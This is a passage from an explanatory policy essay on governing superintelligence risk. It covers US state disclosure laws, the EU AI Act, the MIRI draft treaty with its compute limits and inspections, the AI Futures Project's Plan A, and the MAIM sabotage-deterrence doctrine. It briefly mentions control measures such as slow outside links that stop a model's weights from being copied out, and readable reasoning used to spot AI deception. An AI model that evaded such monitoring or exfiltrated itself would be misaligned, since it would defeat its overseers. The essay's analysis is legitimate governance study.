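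A company that never lets outsiders use a model therefore never has to publish the report on it. But *California SB 53* (2025) still applies to such models, because it defines catastrophic risk to include harm from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of such risks from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). They are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, according to the official digest on Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation.

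State officials could thus learn of a dangerous model that the public had never heard of. But they would depend on the company's judgment of the danger, and the summaries would be three months apart. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and those weeks could have fallen entirely between two summaries.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain that developers must cover in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but don't have to publish a report on a particular model until they are about to deploy it.

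Both laws reserve their heaviest duties for large developers, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that they use the same revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Safe Superintelligence Inc., the company that most resembles Bostrom's secret project, has nothing to sell. As long as its revenue stayed below $500 million, it would have some of the lightest duties. Even if it trained a model above the compute threshold, it would not have to publish a framework or send California summaries of internal risks.

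Whistleblower protection is narrow. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An engineer who came across the same danger by chance, or a safety researcher who told a newspaper, would have to rely on other laws. The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators also removed the outside audits that were in an earlier draft.

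Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could do more than written reports to expose a company that understates what its best model can do, but only if the auditors can examine models the company uses internally.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Most of its duties for developers of general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the European market. Recital 97, one of the notes that explain the Act, exempts some purely internal uses but adds that models posing "systemic risk" should always meet the relevant duties. A company that never offered its best model in Europe could still argue that those duties had not begun. The Act extends the EU's general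 whistleblower protections to people who report violations of it. It excludes AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not cover a secret military project.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not only systems that would meet Bostrom's definition. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These standards could cover unreleased models more directly than the state laws do, but a voluntary accord gives employees no new legal protection. Safe Superintelligence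 Inc. is not among the six companies.

### The MIRI draft agreement

None of these rules limits how capable a model may become, and none would stop a government from running its own secret project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty meant to do both. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing systems. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

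| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of older models with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

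The ban would cover retraining existing models from scratch if they exceeded the permitted compute, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times the limit, and Grok 4, which took about 500 times. Further training is also limited because nobody can recall downloaded weights, but a treaty can forbid large modifications to them.

Countries would have 120 days to put every large cluster of AI chips in a declared, monitored site. A cluster is large if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely break the rule by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would complete a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and one of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years. An unregistered cluster of that size could therefore reach the lower threshold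 easily but would struggle to reach the upper one.

A cheater might instead connect many small clusters over the internet. This would be illegal, because the draft counts chips as one cluster if they work on the same job, no matter how slow their connection is. But inspectors would still have to find the separate sites.

The treaty also has to restrict research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, the time before a legal run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could match one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP now would be

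log(10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>24</sup>) ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

A limit on training alone would become much less effective within a few years. The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on distributed training and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

One weakness is the rule on surprise inspections. A country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council has agreed unanimously. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their intelligence agencies, but a government with something to hide might well accept the suspicion to avoid being found out.

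Scher and colleagues write that the agreement could also fail because of AI projects in countries that refuse to join or secret state projects in countries that do. Delay is also a problem. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. By August 2026, however, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. An agreement signed now would also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive monitoring.

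### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A also relies on data centers that both countries can inspect, but it lets AI keep improving. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments set a ceiling on model capabilities and raise it together, while companies continue to train and sell models below it. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Huge numbers of AIs at that level then work for several years on making superintelligence safe. They run in data centers with outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades.

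Each country regulates its own companies and the other countries check that it does, without a world regulator. Rodriguez and Cox report that the monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center.

The case for allowing progress is that safety researchers learn more from systems close to the dangerous ones, and can use those systems in their work. A deal also lets developers choose safer designs that are less efficient. For example, many models write out their reasoning in words, which people can check for signs of deception. A model that reasoned in a form people couldn't read might be more efficient, but governments could agree to ban such models and let companies make up the difference with more chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a well-executed Plan A a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50 percent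 for ten years of crude compute limits and 20 percent for no slowdown. These are one co-author's guesses, and the first assumes that governments execute the plan well, which is a major uncertainty.

The extra chips would be dangerous if the deal collapsed, because both countries would resume the race with far more hardware than before. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this could cause a fast intelligence explosion that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented. To prevent this, the plan would have the United States build its new data centers in Mongolia, beside China, and China build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its chips there, so each would destroy them before the other could seize them. American chips would also need regular coded messages from China to keep running. Either government seems unlikely to accept this unless it is already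 very frightened of superintelligence.

Governments also have to agree on when to raise the ceiling. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes chip monitoring and the threat to destroy chips in detail but contains no decision procedures. If American officials thought a new model was safe and Chinese officials did not, they would need some way to settle the disagreement. The MIRI draft handles this more simply by keeping its limits in place unless both countries agree to change them.

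Ordinary computers are another gap in Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that someone might eventually gather enough consumer hardware to matter. If production of this hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, the plan suggests limiting it with tradable permits, redesigning consumer chips so they can't train AI, or both.

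### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could also try to stop one another without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no major power would allow a rival to approach superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and expecting this should discourage anyone from starting. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

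Sabotage could begin with spies or hackers who quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, a state could launch an open cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and the site would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. To avoid misunderstandings, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, put data centers far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

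Deterrence only works against a project that somebody has noticed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons why states might misjudge one another. Chips and data centers are easy to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much and leave no visible trace. A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. States would have to watch many laboratories, and their spies could also steal the laboratories' work, which would make the race more tense. A state might miss a rival's superintelligence project, or bomb a data center that a country such as China had built for ordinary cloud computing.

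A simple calculation shows how easily the second mistake could happen. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *p* that a suspicious site is about to produce superintelligence. If it counts only the harm from failing to stop a real project and the harm from attacking an innocent one, it should attack when

*p* > harm of a needless attack ÷ (harm of a needless attack + harm of rival dominance)

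If a state considers a rival's dominance nine times as bad as a needless attack, it will attack whenever its suspicion exceeds 10 percent. At that threshold, about nine in ten attacks would be needless.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. They expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also think the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

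This is a good reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, since states would have reason to attack one another's projects even if nobody had named the doctrine. But it does not explain how to deter a project that nobody has found. The threat may even make secrecy more attractive, because a government that hides its project avoids both inspections and sabotage. Deterrence is probably most useful for enforcing an agreement that already includes monitoring. The MIRI draft uses deterrence in much this way, allowing members to take pre-emptive action against a project that threatens to produce superintelligence.

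### Routes that chip limits miss

Rules that apply to one training run at a time don't cover groups of AI systems. A company could train a model and run 100,000 copies of it in a declared data center without breaking a limit on training. Inspectors would have to test what the copies could do as a group and track what people used them for. Governments could enforce Plan A's ceiling this way if they applied it to groups as well as individual models.

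Chip limits also do little to preserve people's influence if AI takes over their work gradually. In Plan A, AIs become able to do most white-collar jobs, and everyone receives a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend would solve the problem of income, but a government that could pay its citizens so much without needing their work would resemble the oil states that Kulveit and his co-authors use as a comparison. People would need political rights that lasted even when nobody needed their labor.

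Limits on chips would cover brain emulation quite well. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a human brain modeled as spiking neurons needs 6,250 times as much memory as the MIRI draft allows in an unregistered cluster. Even a simplified mouse brain could exceed that limit. The draft also allows governments to restrict connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence.

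These limits barely affect genetic enhancement. A clinic can choose among ten embryos with a DNA test and an ordinary computer. Governments could regulate fertility clinics instead, but they have decades to decide because the children have to grow up first. In a reply to a reader under AI Futures Project's announcement, a Plan A author also gave enhancement little emphasis because enhanced people might build superintelligence sooner.

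The table rates how well each measure would cover each route if governments adopted it and carried it out competently.

| Measure | Company hiding its best model | Secret state project | Gradual public progress | Groups of AI systems | Brain emulation | Genetic enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws and audits | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| MIRI draft agreement | Well | Partly | Well | Partly | Well | No |
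| Plan A | Well | Partly | Well | Partly | Well | No |
| MAIM | If a rival notices | If a rival notices | If it looks like a bid for dominance | If a rival notices | If a rival notices | No |
| Broad whistleblower protection | Well | Partly | Little needed | Partly | Well | Partly |

Whistleblower protection is the only measure in the table that covers every route at least partly, because a person can report a hidden clinic as easily as a hidden data center. The MIRI draft's version is unusually broad. It protects anyone who reports a violation or any other activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent such reports, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Existing American laws offer nothing comparable. Even this measure weakens as AI systems replace the people who might speak up.

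Rules also stay effective longer if someone can revise them quickly. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the limit on training or on the size of unregistered clusters in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. This would help if someone discovered a way to train AI with much less compute, but not if the discovery stayed secret.

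### Where talks between the United States and China stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China are talking about AI but are far from either agreement. After a September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks included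 this agreement.

Neither government has announced limits on training, a shared register of chips or inspections of data centers. The incident channel resembles the first stage of the MIRI proposal, which covers transparency and measures to build trust. It could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, but a government with a secret project could leave that project out of its reports.
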